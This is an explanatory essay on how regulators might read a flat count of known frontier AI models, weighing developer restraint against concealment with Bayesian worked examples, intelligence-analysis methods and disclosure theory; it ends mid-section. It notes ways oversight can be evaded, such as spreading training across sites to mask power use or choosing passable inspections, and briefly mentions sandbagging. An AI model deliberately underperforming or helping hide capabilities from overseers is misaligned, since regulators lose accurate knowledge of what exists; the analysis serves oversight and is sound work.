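# Reading flat or held-back model counts in AI development: restraint, concealment and how to tell them apart

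## What observers see, and what a flat count could mean

Companies that develop large AI models do most of that work out of public view. Outsiders follow it through chip sales, data centres and the models that companies announce. A model count is flat when the number of highly capable models known to outsiders stops growing while the computing power for training such models keeps growing. This could mean that developers are holding back out of caution or that they are hiding something. There may also be more ordinary explanations, and nobody can tell which is right from the count alone.

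A case from 2026 shows why a flat count is hard to interpret. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the number of known models with a larger training run had been zero for over a year. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Suppose a regulator has to tell a minister why the count stayed at zero.

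The regulator's first problem is that the zero may be wrong. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ calculations, about twice the figure for Grok 4. OpenAI began rolling out Astra in September 2026. If the estimate is right, the count should have been at least one by then, and Epoch AI's line was either out of date or based on a stricter standard of evidence.

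### Training compute, pretraining and post-training

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a developer ran, and for how long, can estimate it:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

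Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this relation to convert FLOP into dollars. They assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of the Nvidia H800 chip's peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35 percent, 200,000 of these chips would complete a run of Grok 4's size, the largest known, in about 84 days. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which have the same peak speed. The flat count looks odd because OpenAI could, on paper, have matched that run in the same time with a little over a tenth of its chips.

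In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of data, such as the next word of a text. Post-training then draws out and shapes what the pretrained model can do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives an admittedly simplified account in which a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a large unstructured dataset, then elicits the model's latent abilities by prompting, finetuning (further training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches a model to do things such as solve science problems and write code, and to behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

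A developer can post-train the same pretrained model repeatedly, producing a series of better models without another big pretraining run. A count based on training compute may therefore hardly change while abilities rise.

### The path from training to release

Outsiders see most at the start and end of a model's development. At the start, they can see data centres. Epoch AI tracks these through satellite images and permits, and works out developers' computing power from financial filings, analysts' estimates and the developers' own disclosures of electrical capacity. This gives an upper limit on what a developer could train, but a satellite image does not show whether the chips inside a data centre are training a new model or answering users' questions.

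During training, a developer learns how good its model is by tracking log-perplexity, the model's average error in predicting data kept out of its training (lower is better). Outsiders learn almost nothing during this time. Kaplan writes that labs rarely share this kind of data, though OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve in late 2026.

A developer may also deploy a model internally, using it in its own work before release or without releasing it at all. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, say that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release, while staff test and refine them. During those months a model can be useful in-house, above all for writing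 code and doing AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal deployment shapes later releases, because a company that speeds up its research with its best systems is deciding, out of public view, which public systems will exist and when.

Outsiders sometimes see traces of unreleased models. Early in November 2026, *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, collected several. Some users of OpenAI's coding tool had found an entry for an unannounced "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage statistics, and someone had spotted a hidden label for "Mythos 5.5" in the code of Anthropic's website. Neither company had confirmed anything. OpenAI's chart of its models later that month included a GPT-6.2, so that trace seems to have been real. The article also covers files that purported to be a snapshot of the next Mythos model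 in training. Those files were fake, so an observer who counts every trace will include some models that do not exist.

The public learns more when a developer releases a model. People learn its name and can test it, and the developer usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used for training.

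### Inventory, restraint and concealment

The model inventory is all the highly capable models that a developer has trained, released or not. The visible count covers those that an outside observer knows of. A held-back model is one that the developer has trained but not released to the public, for whatever reason, and it can still be visible. In August 2025, as Delaney and Acharya recount, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that would stay unreleased for months. It was visible because OpenAI had announced the result. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart also has a point for its next internal model. OpenAI added that model to the visible count by plotting it.

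"Restraint" can mean two different decisions. Restraint in release is keeping a model from the public because of its risks, perhaps while still using it internally. Restraint in development is deciding, because of the risks, not to train a more capable model or to train it later. The visible count may look the same either way. But after restraint in release, the model still exists, so a thief could steal it, and the developer's researchers may be using it to build its successor. If a policy aims to slow AI development, restraint in development serves that aim, but restraint in release may not.

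Whether a developer's silence is non-disclosure or concealment depends on the law as well as the facts. Non-disclosure is lawful silence about a model that no rule requires the developer to report. Concealment is hiding a model that the developer must report, or misleading observers about it. The two are easily confused. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, calls the best models in the world "clandestine" and describes them as models that the top companies have just finished training and that only those companies know about. That fairly describes a gap in what the government sees, but not wrongdoing, since every model goes through a period when only its developer knows about it.

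Whether a developer can lawfully stay silent about a model depends on the reporting regime, meaning the legal or voluntary rules on what developers must tell authorities or the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, distinguish public documents such as system cards from the private periodic reports that new laws in California, New York and the EU call for. An authority can therefore know about a model that the public doesn't, without anyone concealing anything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists among the rules' weaknesses an unclear distinction between "research", which is exempt, and "deployment", which is not. If a company's engineers use a new model every day, the company might sincerely call that research while a regulator calls it concealment, and a court could have to settle the dispute.

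### Six explanations

| Explanation | How it yields a flat visible count | The inventory meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Because of the risks, the developer does not train a more capable model, or trains one and does not release it. | Flat under restraint in development, growing under restraint in release |
| Concealment | The developer trains a model that it must report, then hides it or misleads observers about it. | Growing |
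| Disappointing training results | The developer trains a large model, finds it little better than its existing ones, and shelves it. | Flat, since the new model adds no high capability |
| Compute spent on other things | New chips go to experiments, post-training and serving users, so no larger training run takes place. | Flat, or growing through post-training |
| Ordinary delay before release | The new model is still in testing and refinement and will enter the count some months later. | Growing |
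| Gaps in the counting | The developer releases a capable model that the counters miss or place below their threshold. | Growing |

In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* asked why OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, when each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times more than the one before. Disappointment with GPT-4.5 was part of the answer. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI still released GPT-4.5, so the disappointment didn't directly lower the count, but it may have done so indirectly by making an even larger run look like a bad investment.

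Competing uses of compute were the other part of the explanation. By You's estimate, a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve users and run experiments. Reasoning models, which gain their strength in post-training, offered similar improvements with far less compute. The chips were also spread across several sites, which makes training less efficient. Denain and Wu point out that before the final run behind a named model, companies also pay for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and models that they never release. Even a huge new data centre is ambiguous evidence, because Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects larger sites to increase both the experiments and the final runs. Much of the world's chip growth may also have nothing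 to do with the leading developers, since Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably goes elsewhere.

An outsider could test this explanation directly with figures on how each developer divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such figures, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents.

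Gaps in model counts are easy to underrate. Epoch AI counts only notable models that a developer has publicly announced and whose training compute it can estimate. When developers disclose too little, it sometimes guesses the compute from benchmark scores. A count by compute can also miss important models. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a December 2026 article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic says it trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A count that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would leave all of those models out. However, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) replied that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its strongest models having used more.

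Several of these explanations can hold at once, and probably do most of the time. A developer might use most of its new chips to serve paying users, train one large model with the rest, keep it in-house for five months of testing, and add two months because the tests found a worrying skill at hacking. Its motives may also be mixed. Delaney and Acharya list safety testing among the reasons for keeping a model internal, along with not wanting to give competitors a tool that speeds up research. Keeping a model back purely for that advantage fits best under delay, though the delay may never end. It is not restraint, and if no rule requires a report, it is not concealment either.

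### Why the answer matters

For a regulator, each explanation calls for a different response. Concealment calls for inspections and penalties, but these wouldn't fix a gap in the counting, which requires better data. A developer that holds back a dangerous model from release still has to protect it from thieves and saboteurs, while one that holds back development doesn't yet have such a model to protect. Delaney and Acharya describe American policymakers as "flying blind" on this, and want the government's voluntary testing of models to begin earlier than the eve of release. They also suggest that in the months between a model's first internal use and its release, cybersecurity firms could use it to find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers get anything comparable. Officials can help arrange that only if they know the model exists.

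A rival company or state that sees a flat count has to decide whether to slow down or speed up, and either choice can be a mistake. If it takes concealment for restraint, it may slow down while the other side pulls ahead. It may also mistake an ordinary delay or a failed training run for concealment and race against a model that does not exist, in which case the other side, seeing this, loses its own reason to wait.

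Forecasters often estimate the rate of progress from the models they can see. If a flat count comes from disappointing results, they should expect slower progress. If it comes from delay, several models may arrive within a few months of one another, and forecasters who mistook the quiet period for a slowdown will be wrong by about the length of the delay. Restraint in release makes forecasting even harder, because internal progress may be speeding up while the public record is flat.

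## How far a flat count should change a belief

The regulator who has to explain the zero to a minister already holds some opinion of the developers. The flat count should shift that opinion by some amount, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount. In its odds form, the rule compares two explanations, A and B:

odds of A over B after an observation = odds of A over B before it × likelihood ratio

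likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if A is true ÷ probability of the observation if B is true

An observation helps decide between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than the other. If a flat count is 80 percent likely under both restraint and concealment, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however unusual the flat count looks.

### When not seeing something counts

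A flat count is some evidence that no larger model exists, despite the popular slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. A regulator who took the slogan literally would wrongly ignore the count. Suppose outsiders would notice a larger model with probability p if it existed, and would mistakenly report one with a smaller probability q if it didn't. The probability of seeing nothing is then 1 − p if the model exists and 1 − q if it doesn't. Since p is larger than q, seeing nothing is less likely if the model exists, so it always counts at least a little against the model's existence.

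A flat count may change a belief very little. Let p be the chance of a sighting if the model exists, and q the chance of one if it doesn't. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.01, seeing nothing cuts the odds that the model exists about tenfold. If p is only 0.05, seeing nothing cuts them by about 4 percent, although a sighting would still have raised them fivefold. Philosophers of science discuss the same asymmetry with fossils. If two living species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, then animals intermediate between them once lived. Finding a fossil of one supports the shared ancestor. Not finding one counts against it only weakly, because the fossil record is patchy.

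In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons in the near term, and India then tested them. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) uses this case to distinguish an unproven hypothesis from a disproved one. Before reporting that there is no evidence for a hypothesis, an analyst should ask whether anyone could realistically expect to see evidence if it were true. A government that hides its preparations for a test will leave little to see. The chapter therefore advises keeping deception on the list of hypotheses until an analyst has disproved it, or has at least searched systematically for evidence of it and found none.

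How much a failure to find hidden computing power should change a belief depends heavily on the size of the suspected site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to enforce international AI agreements, estimates that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million AI chips and that 15.7 million of them can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million chips for the largest possible hidden cluster. Failing to find a secret site is therefore strong evidence against one with five million chips, but much weaker evidence against one with 10,000. *Additional research for Plan A* includes an estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before an international deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of it. If that is right, the lack of unambiguous evidence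 is almost no evidence against diversion on that scale. A company can also hide a model without a secret site, by training it in a known data centre.

Brewer objects to this approach in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* He points out that scientists who study the deep past often argue from missing evidence, even where they had little reason to expect to find any. He thinks they are entitled to, because the argument gives them a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions that connect the main hypothesis with what they should find. This seems a fair description of how researchers behave, and a regulator could likewise use a flat count as a prompt to find out whether a larger model would have left traces. But the argument doesn't establish how far to change a belief, and the regulator's odds should stay about where they were until someone has investigated.

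The regulator should also use the fullest description of the observation it has. Outsiders saw no larger model appear, but they also saw chip sales grow and had Anthropic's statement about the compute behind its 2026 models. Together, these facts support the explanation that compute went to post-training and other uses more than the absence of a larger model does alone.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The regulator gives each explanation a prior, its probability before anyone looks at the count, and estimates how often each would lead to a flat count. Delay before release and gaps in the counting share a row.

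| Explanation | Prior | Probability of a flat count | After the flat count | After a clean inspection as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 15% | 0.8 | 20% | 21% |
| Concealment | 10% | 0.7 | 11% | 4% |
| Disappointing training results | 15% | 0.6 | 15% | 16% |
| Compute spent on other things | 35% | 0.6 | 34% | 37% |
| Delay or counting gaps | 25% | 0.5 | 20% | 22% |

None of the probabilities in the third column is 1, since one developer may, for example, hold back while a less cautious rival pushes the count up. To get the fourth column, the regulator multiplies each prior by the probability beside it and divides by the sum of all five products, which is 0.615.

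The odds of restraint over concealment start at 0.15 ÷ 0.10, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, about 1.14, so the flat count raises the odds only slightly, to about 1.7. The probabilities of restraint and concealment each rise by at most a few percentage points, mainly at the expense of delay and counting gaps. Someone who already suspected the developers and someone who already admired them could therefore both correctly cite the flat count as weak support.

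The length of the flat period could matter more. If developers usually release a model within six months, delay explains a flat quarter quite well but a flat year badly, so the regulator should lower the 0.5 as the months pass. But the other four explanations gain probability in proportion to what they already had, so the odds between restraint and concealment stay at 1.7.

### What a clean inspection is worth

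Suppose an inspector then visits the developer and finds nothing wrong. Suppose also that such inspections catch concealment 70 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when nothing is concealed. A clean result then has a probability of 0.3 under concealment and 0.9 under each of the other explanations, so the odds of restraint over concealment triple, from about 1.7 to about 5.1.

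In general, a clean inspection multiplies the odds of concealment over any other explanation by

(1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

which is one third in the example. Nearly everything here depends on the detection rate. If the inspector would catch concealment 90 percent of the time, the factor falls to one ninth. At 30 percent it is 0.78, and the visit was barely worth making. Getting rid of false alarms altogether would only change the factor from 0.33 to 0.30.

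An alarm from the inspector multiplies the odds of concealment by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, a ratio of 7 here. If the regulator had received an alarm after the flat count, the probability of concealment would have risen from 11 to 47 percent. A regulator who imposed penalties on that alarm alone would punish innocent developers slightly more often than guilty ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the same alarm would have raised that probability to 90 percent.

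After the inspection, the odds are 5.1 to 1 in favour of restraint over concealment, but the probability of restraint is only 21 percent (last column), barely more than before. The most likely explanation is still that the chips went to other things. The inspection could not separate restraint from the ordinary explanations, because it would have come out clean whichever of them was true. The regulator needs different evidence to do that, such as a breakdown of the developer's compute.

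The 70 percent also has to be the detection rate for this developer. A company with something to hide will agree most readily to inspections it expects to pass, so if it gets to choose the inspection, the true rate could be far below the average for all inspections.

### Different starting points

The next table repeats the calculation for two other regulators with different priors, to show how much of the answer comes from the priors. Both regulators use the same probabilities for the flat count and the same inspection, and they divide the remaining prior probability among the ordinary explanations in the same proportions as before.

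| Regulator | Prior for restraint | Prior for concealment | Starting odds, restraint over concealment | After the flat count | After the clean inspection | Final probability of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 4% |
| Distrustful | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.1 | 14% |
| Trusting | 30% | 2% | 15 | 17 | 51 | 0.7% |

The trusting regulator's starting odds are 45 times those of the distrustful one. The factor of 1.14 from the flat count is tiny by comparison, and even the factor of 3 from the inspection leaves them far apart. The distrustful regulator would need four independent clean inspections to pass the trusting one's starting odds. So when two officials disagree about what the same flat count means, they almost certainly disagreed beforehand, and they would do better to argue about their priors, for example about how often this developer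 has misled anyone in the past.

### Repeated reports and missing explanations

Under Bayes' rule, the regulator can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, given each explanation. Suppose three newspapers report that a developer has a hidden model, and that such a report is four times as probable if the developer is concealing one as if it isn't. If the newspapers found this out separately, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the probability of concealment rises from 11 to 89 percent. If all three relied on the same anonymous employee, the combined ratio is still 4, and the probability rises only to 34 percent. Readers may be unable to tell which is the case.

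Twelve monthly model counts from one institute, all limited to models that developers have announced, are much weaker evidence than twelve independent observations, because whatever the institute missed in January it probably missed in December too. Repeating an inspection with the same method has the same drawback. If the first inspector missed a model because it ran on a server outside the agreed list, the second will miss it for the same reason.

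People who weigh evidence without doing the arithmetic can change their beliefs too little. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* describes an experiment that gave subjects successive pieces of evidence about whether a war was coming. For each piece, they judged how much more likely that evidence would be under each of several war hypotheses than under peace. When their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for a war hypothesis, they typically concluded 2 to 1. If the ratios were sound and the pieces independent, the subjects lost much of the information in the evidence. Where the pieces overlapped, some of their caution may have been sensible.

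The other common error is to test only two explanations when others are possible. If the regulator had considered only restraint and concealment, the flat count and the clean inspection together would have put the probability of restraint at 84 percent. With all the explanations included, it is 21 percent. The odds of restraint against concealment are 5.1 to 1 in both calculations, but the first is wrong because it leaves out every other explanation. Two explanations are enough when they cover every possibility. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* identifies strategic warning as the kind of problem that suits the theorem, where the analyst weighs an imminent attack against no imminent attack. The proper alternative to concealment is likewise "no concealment", which includes restraint and all the ordinary explanations.

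### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer designed analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, to guard against this second error. A group of people from different backgrounds first list every explanation they can think of. They then list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't. They draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and work along each row, marking whether the item is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. They remove any item that fits every explanation, which Heuer compares to a fever, from which a doctor learns that a patient is ill but not much about the illness.

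The analysts work down the columns only after that, and they judge the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies to be the likeliest. Consistent items count for much less, because it is easy to compile a long list of them for almost any reasonable explanation. The analysts then check how far the conclusion rests on a few items that might be wrong or planted, report on all the explanations and not just the likeliest, and write down which future events would change their minds.

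In the invented example, the flat count is consistent with all five explanations, so analysts using ACH would probably delete it and lose little by doing so. The clean inspection counts against concealment. The other four explanations remain tied with no inconsistencies, and ACH has no step that brings in the priors that would separate them.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the work. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day of ACH training and told the other half to solve the problem however they liked. The analysts had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up, from 5 to 45 percent, and how common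 each of 12 characteristics, such as the language spoken, was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the man most likely belonged to the Conda, with a probability of 46 percent, ahead of the larger Dengo tribe at 31 percent.

Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36 percent) chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 people in the untrained group (33 percent). Guessing at random among four tribes would have scored 25 percent.

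The training did change how people worked. Trained analysts were more likely to use all the evidence. They were also far more likely to consider which items distinguished between the tribes (80 percent versus 32 percent) and to check how their conclusion depended on their assumptions (60 percent versus 4 percent). But only 12 percent used the population shares, compared with 52 percent of untrained analysts. Most trained analysts ended up with ties in their rankings, and more than a third reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. None of the untrained analysts whose work could be checked had such a mismatch.

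The experiment doesn't show that ACH is ineffective. With about 25 people in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as Heuer's rules require, so the experiment tested a half-day course in ACH rather than ACH as Heuer wrote it. Such a course is roughly what a busy agency would give its staff. The task was also much tidier than real intelligence work, with every explanation supplied and every probability known. Dhami and colleagues argue that this should have favoured ACH, and that less clear-cut problems would hardly suit it better. That seems plausible for the arithmetic, but it is less clear for the first step, listing the explanations. The experiment did that step for the analysts, and it is where a regulator thinking only about restraint and concealment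 most needs help.

Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning, supported by software, as one alternative to ACH. The change is small, because Heuer's chapter already allows analysts to replace the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing the evidence under each explanation. A regulator who does that and adds priors has the table in the worked example. Choosing the numbers is the hard part. The CIA's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* reports on three Bayesian studies and acknowledges many limitations of the method. The most complex, on the Middle East, gave less satisfying results than the other two.

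## Theory and experiments on withheld information

To use Bayes' rule, the regulator needs to know how likely a developer is to stay silent under each explanation. A developer chooses what to disclose, partly based on how it expects outsiders to interpret its silence, whereas gaps in the fossil record are accidental. Economists have studied such choices since about 1980, mostly those made by salesmen and company managers. They started from an argument that outsiders should be able to infer nearly all the withheld information from the silence itself.

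### Why silence should unravel

Suppose a developer has tested a new model and given it a score from 1 to 5. Investors know that a score exists, think all five scores are equally likely, and value the company at their best estimate of the score. Publishing the score costs nothing and investors can check it, so the developer can withhold the score but can't lie about it.

If no developer ever published, investors would estimate 3, the average. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by publishing. Investors can work this out, so they take silence to mean 1, 2 or 3 and lower their estimate to 2. Now a developer with a 3 publishes, and the estimate for silence falls to 1.5. That gives a developer with a 2 a reason to publish, after which silence can only mean 1.

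In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of what economists call unravelling. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can be as vague as he likes, so long as he says nothing false. If he says the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may conclude that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

An equilibrium is a situation in which neither party gains by changing behaviour alone. That isn't enough to guarantee disclosure, because the salesman could say nothing useful while the buyer ignored every report, and neither would gain by changing alone. Milgrom therefore requires a sequential equilibrium, in which the buyer can't resolve to ignore a report that bears on the decision. He proves that in every such equilibrium the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase. The salesman always has the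 option of full disclosure, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would:

estimate from the full data ≤ estimate from the salesman's report

Whatever the data are, the salesman never lets his report lead the buyer to a lower estimate than the data would. A buyer who interprets reports correctly is right on average, so estimates based on the report must have the same average as estimates based on the data. If the report ever produced a higher estimate than the data, it would have to produce a lower one in some other case. Since it never does, the two estimates are always equal.

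Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman then reports his best results, and the buyer assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if an AI developer ran 40 tests and published ten in its system card, a reader could assume that the other 30 went no better than the weakest of the ten. This extension to AI is an inference and only approximate, because Milgrom's proof requires comparable, independent results and a buyer who knows how many there are.

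### Costs and doubt

Unravelling stops early if disclosure does the firm enough harm. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia (1983) analysed a manager whose firm loses value by disclosing, for instance because competitors can use the information. Suppose publishing lowers the value of the developer in the example by 1.2 points. A developer with a 5 still publishes, and then one with a 4 does too. Investors now estimate silent developers at 2. A developer with a 3 would be worth only 1.8 if it published, so it stays silent, and the process ends with three of the five scores hidden.

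It also stops early if outsiders doubt that there is anything to disclose, the case Dye (1985) analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose investors think there is a 50 percent chance that a developer hasn't tested its model, and that untested models would score 3 on average. Investors can't tell silent developers with a poor score from those with no score, so they estimate both at about 2.6, and developers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. If the chance of no test falls to 10 percent, the estimate drops to about 1.7 and only a developer with a 1 gains from silence.

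*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* reaches a similar result for a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and keeps quiet about low quality, and the buyer can't tell that silence from an inconclusive test, so some information always stays hidden. Milgrom saw that his own result depended on ruling out this confusion. His buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption he calls extreme.

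For held-back models the assumption is even harder to accept. Outsiders may not know whether a larger model exists, since a developer that has none is as silent as one that is hiding a model. A regulator could reduce the doubt by requiring every developer to state regularly whether it has a model above a certain size. Developers that stayed silent would then be breaking a rule, and an inspector could expose those that falsely reported having none.

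Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that better outside information can leave the receiver worse off if disclosure is costly. A developer with good news may not disclose it if it expects outside analysts to correct a low estimate anyway. This drawback disappears if concealment is costly instead, because a developer that expects exposure has less reason to hide something. A better satellite count of data centres might therefore discourage voluntary disclosure where disclosure is costly, but encourage it where concealment is costly.

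### Do people read silence sceptically?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or send nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed higher. Disclosure was free and receivers knew that the sender had a number, so according to the theory only senders with a 1 should have stayed silent.

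Senders disclosed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing.

A small overestimate by receivers is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, so the best guess is 1.5. If receivers guess 2.2 instead, which is only 0.7 too high, a sender with a 2 earns more by hiding the number than by showing it, and has no reason to stop.

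Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers got no repeated feedback. Receivers who learn after every round what the sender withheld can correct their guesses. Outsiders watching AI developers get little such feedback. A regulator may learn what a company withheld only years later, or never. The no-feedback result is therefore more relevant to a flat model count, although professional investors and regulators have more time, more money at stake and more background knowledge than players in a laboratory game. The experiment can't show how far those advantages would make up for the missing feedback.

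### A developer with two audiences

In all these theoretical models, the silent party wants everyone to think as highly of it as possible, but an AI developer may not want this. Investors reward a highly capable AI system, while a regulator may restrict one, so the same test result can be good news for one audience and bad news for the other. The following is an inference from disclosure theory, with invented numbers.

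Suppose a developer's new model is equally likely to be strong or weak. Investors pay the developer 10 for proof that the model is strong and nothing for proof that it is weak. The regulator imposes restrictions that cost the developer 8 if it is at least 60 percent sure that the model is strong.

| What the developer does | From investors | Cost of restrictions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a strong result | 10 | 8 | 2 |
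| Publishes a weak result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays silent, while outsiders think strong and weak equally likely | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The developer does best by staying silent whichever model it has. Outsiders therefore learn nothing from the silence and keep their 50:50 estimate, which makes silence worth 5. Unraveling does not occur, even though disclosure is free and everyone knows a result exists.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here. If outsiders expect developers with strong models to publish, they take silence to mean a weak model. Silence then has a payoff of 0, so a developer with a strong model publishes to get a payoff of 2. Because both outcomes are stable, a regulator can't tell which one holds from a developer's incentives alone. If silence is the custom in an industry, developers with strong and weak models are about equally likely to stay silent, and the regulator's likelihood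 ratio is close to 1.

The regulator could get silent developers to publish by announcing that it will restrict them as if their models were strong. Silence would then be worth 5 − 8 = −3, so both kinds of developer would publish. But this works only if a developer with a weak model can prove that it is weak, which is harder than proving that a model is strong. A high score on a difficult test shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may come from a poorly run test or from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

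Confidential reports would let the regulator learn the result without the investors learning it. A developer with a strong model would still have no reason to submit a report voluntarily, so the reports would have to be compulsory.

A model of military secrecy in Hummel (2015), *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, has almost the same structure. A country faces two possible adversaries, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to attack pre-emptively if it is building up strength. Whether the country stays ambiguous in equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. The accuracy of intelligence matters for AI too, because a developer can't stay ambiguous about something that outsiders can find out.

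### Costly signals and indices

A developer that isn't hiding anything may want outsiders to know it. Simply saying so doesn't help much, since a developer that is hiding something can say the same thing for nothing. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an action that separates the two because it costs them different amounts:

cost to an honest developer < benefit of belief < cost to a dishonest one

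Suppose a developer gains 3 from being believed, and loses 1 by opening its computing records if it is honest but 10 if it is dishonest. Only the honest developer opens them. Opening the records separates the two because their losses differ, and an action can involve a large loss without creating that difference. Holding a model back from sale costs a developer that wants a private research tool as much revenue as one that fears the model's risks, so the lost revenue can't separate restraint in release from secrecy for advantage. A developer whose new model is a disappointment loses almost nothing by shelving it, and can describe the decision as caution.

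The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note, and a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest actor. An index is a statement or action that observers believe is inherently linked to an actor's abilities or intentions. A company's announcement that it has paused training is a signal. The electricity its data centre uses is closer to an index, because large training runs can't happen without power. An index can mislead when that link is weaker than observers believe. For example, a developer that knows observers watch its power use could spread its training over several sites, or run it alongside other work that uses just as much electricity.

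*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that in October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built quickly in response. By 1961, when the Americans learned that the estimates were wrong, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four.

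The launch of Sputnik that same month was an index of Soviet rocketry that nobody could dismiss as a boast. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. The Americans thus raced in response to both the false claim and the real demonstration. A claim that is easy to make can still have large effects when it frightens listeners who can't check it.

### Why an actor may prefer ambiguity

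A state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspection. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt. He thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack.

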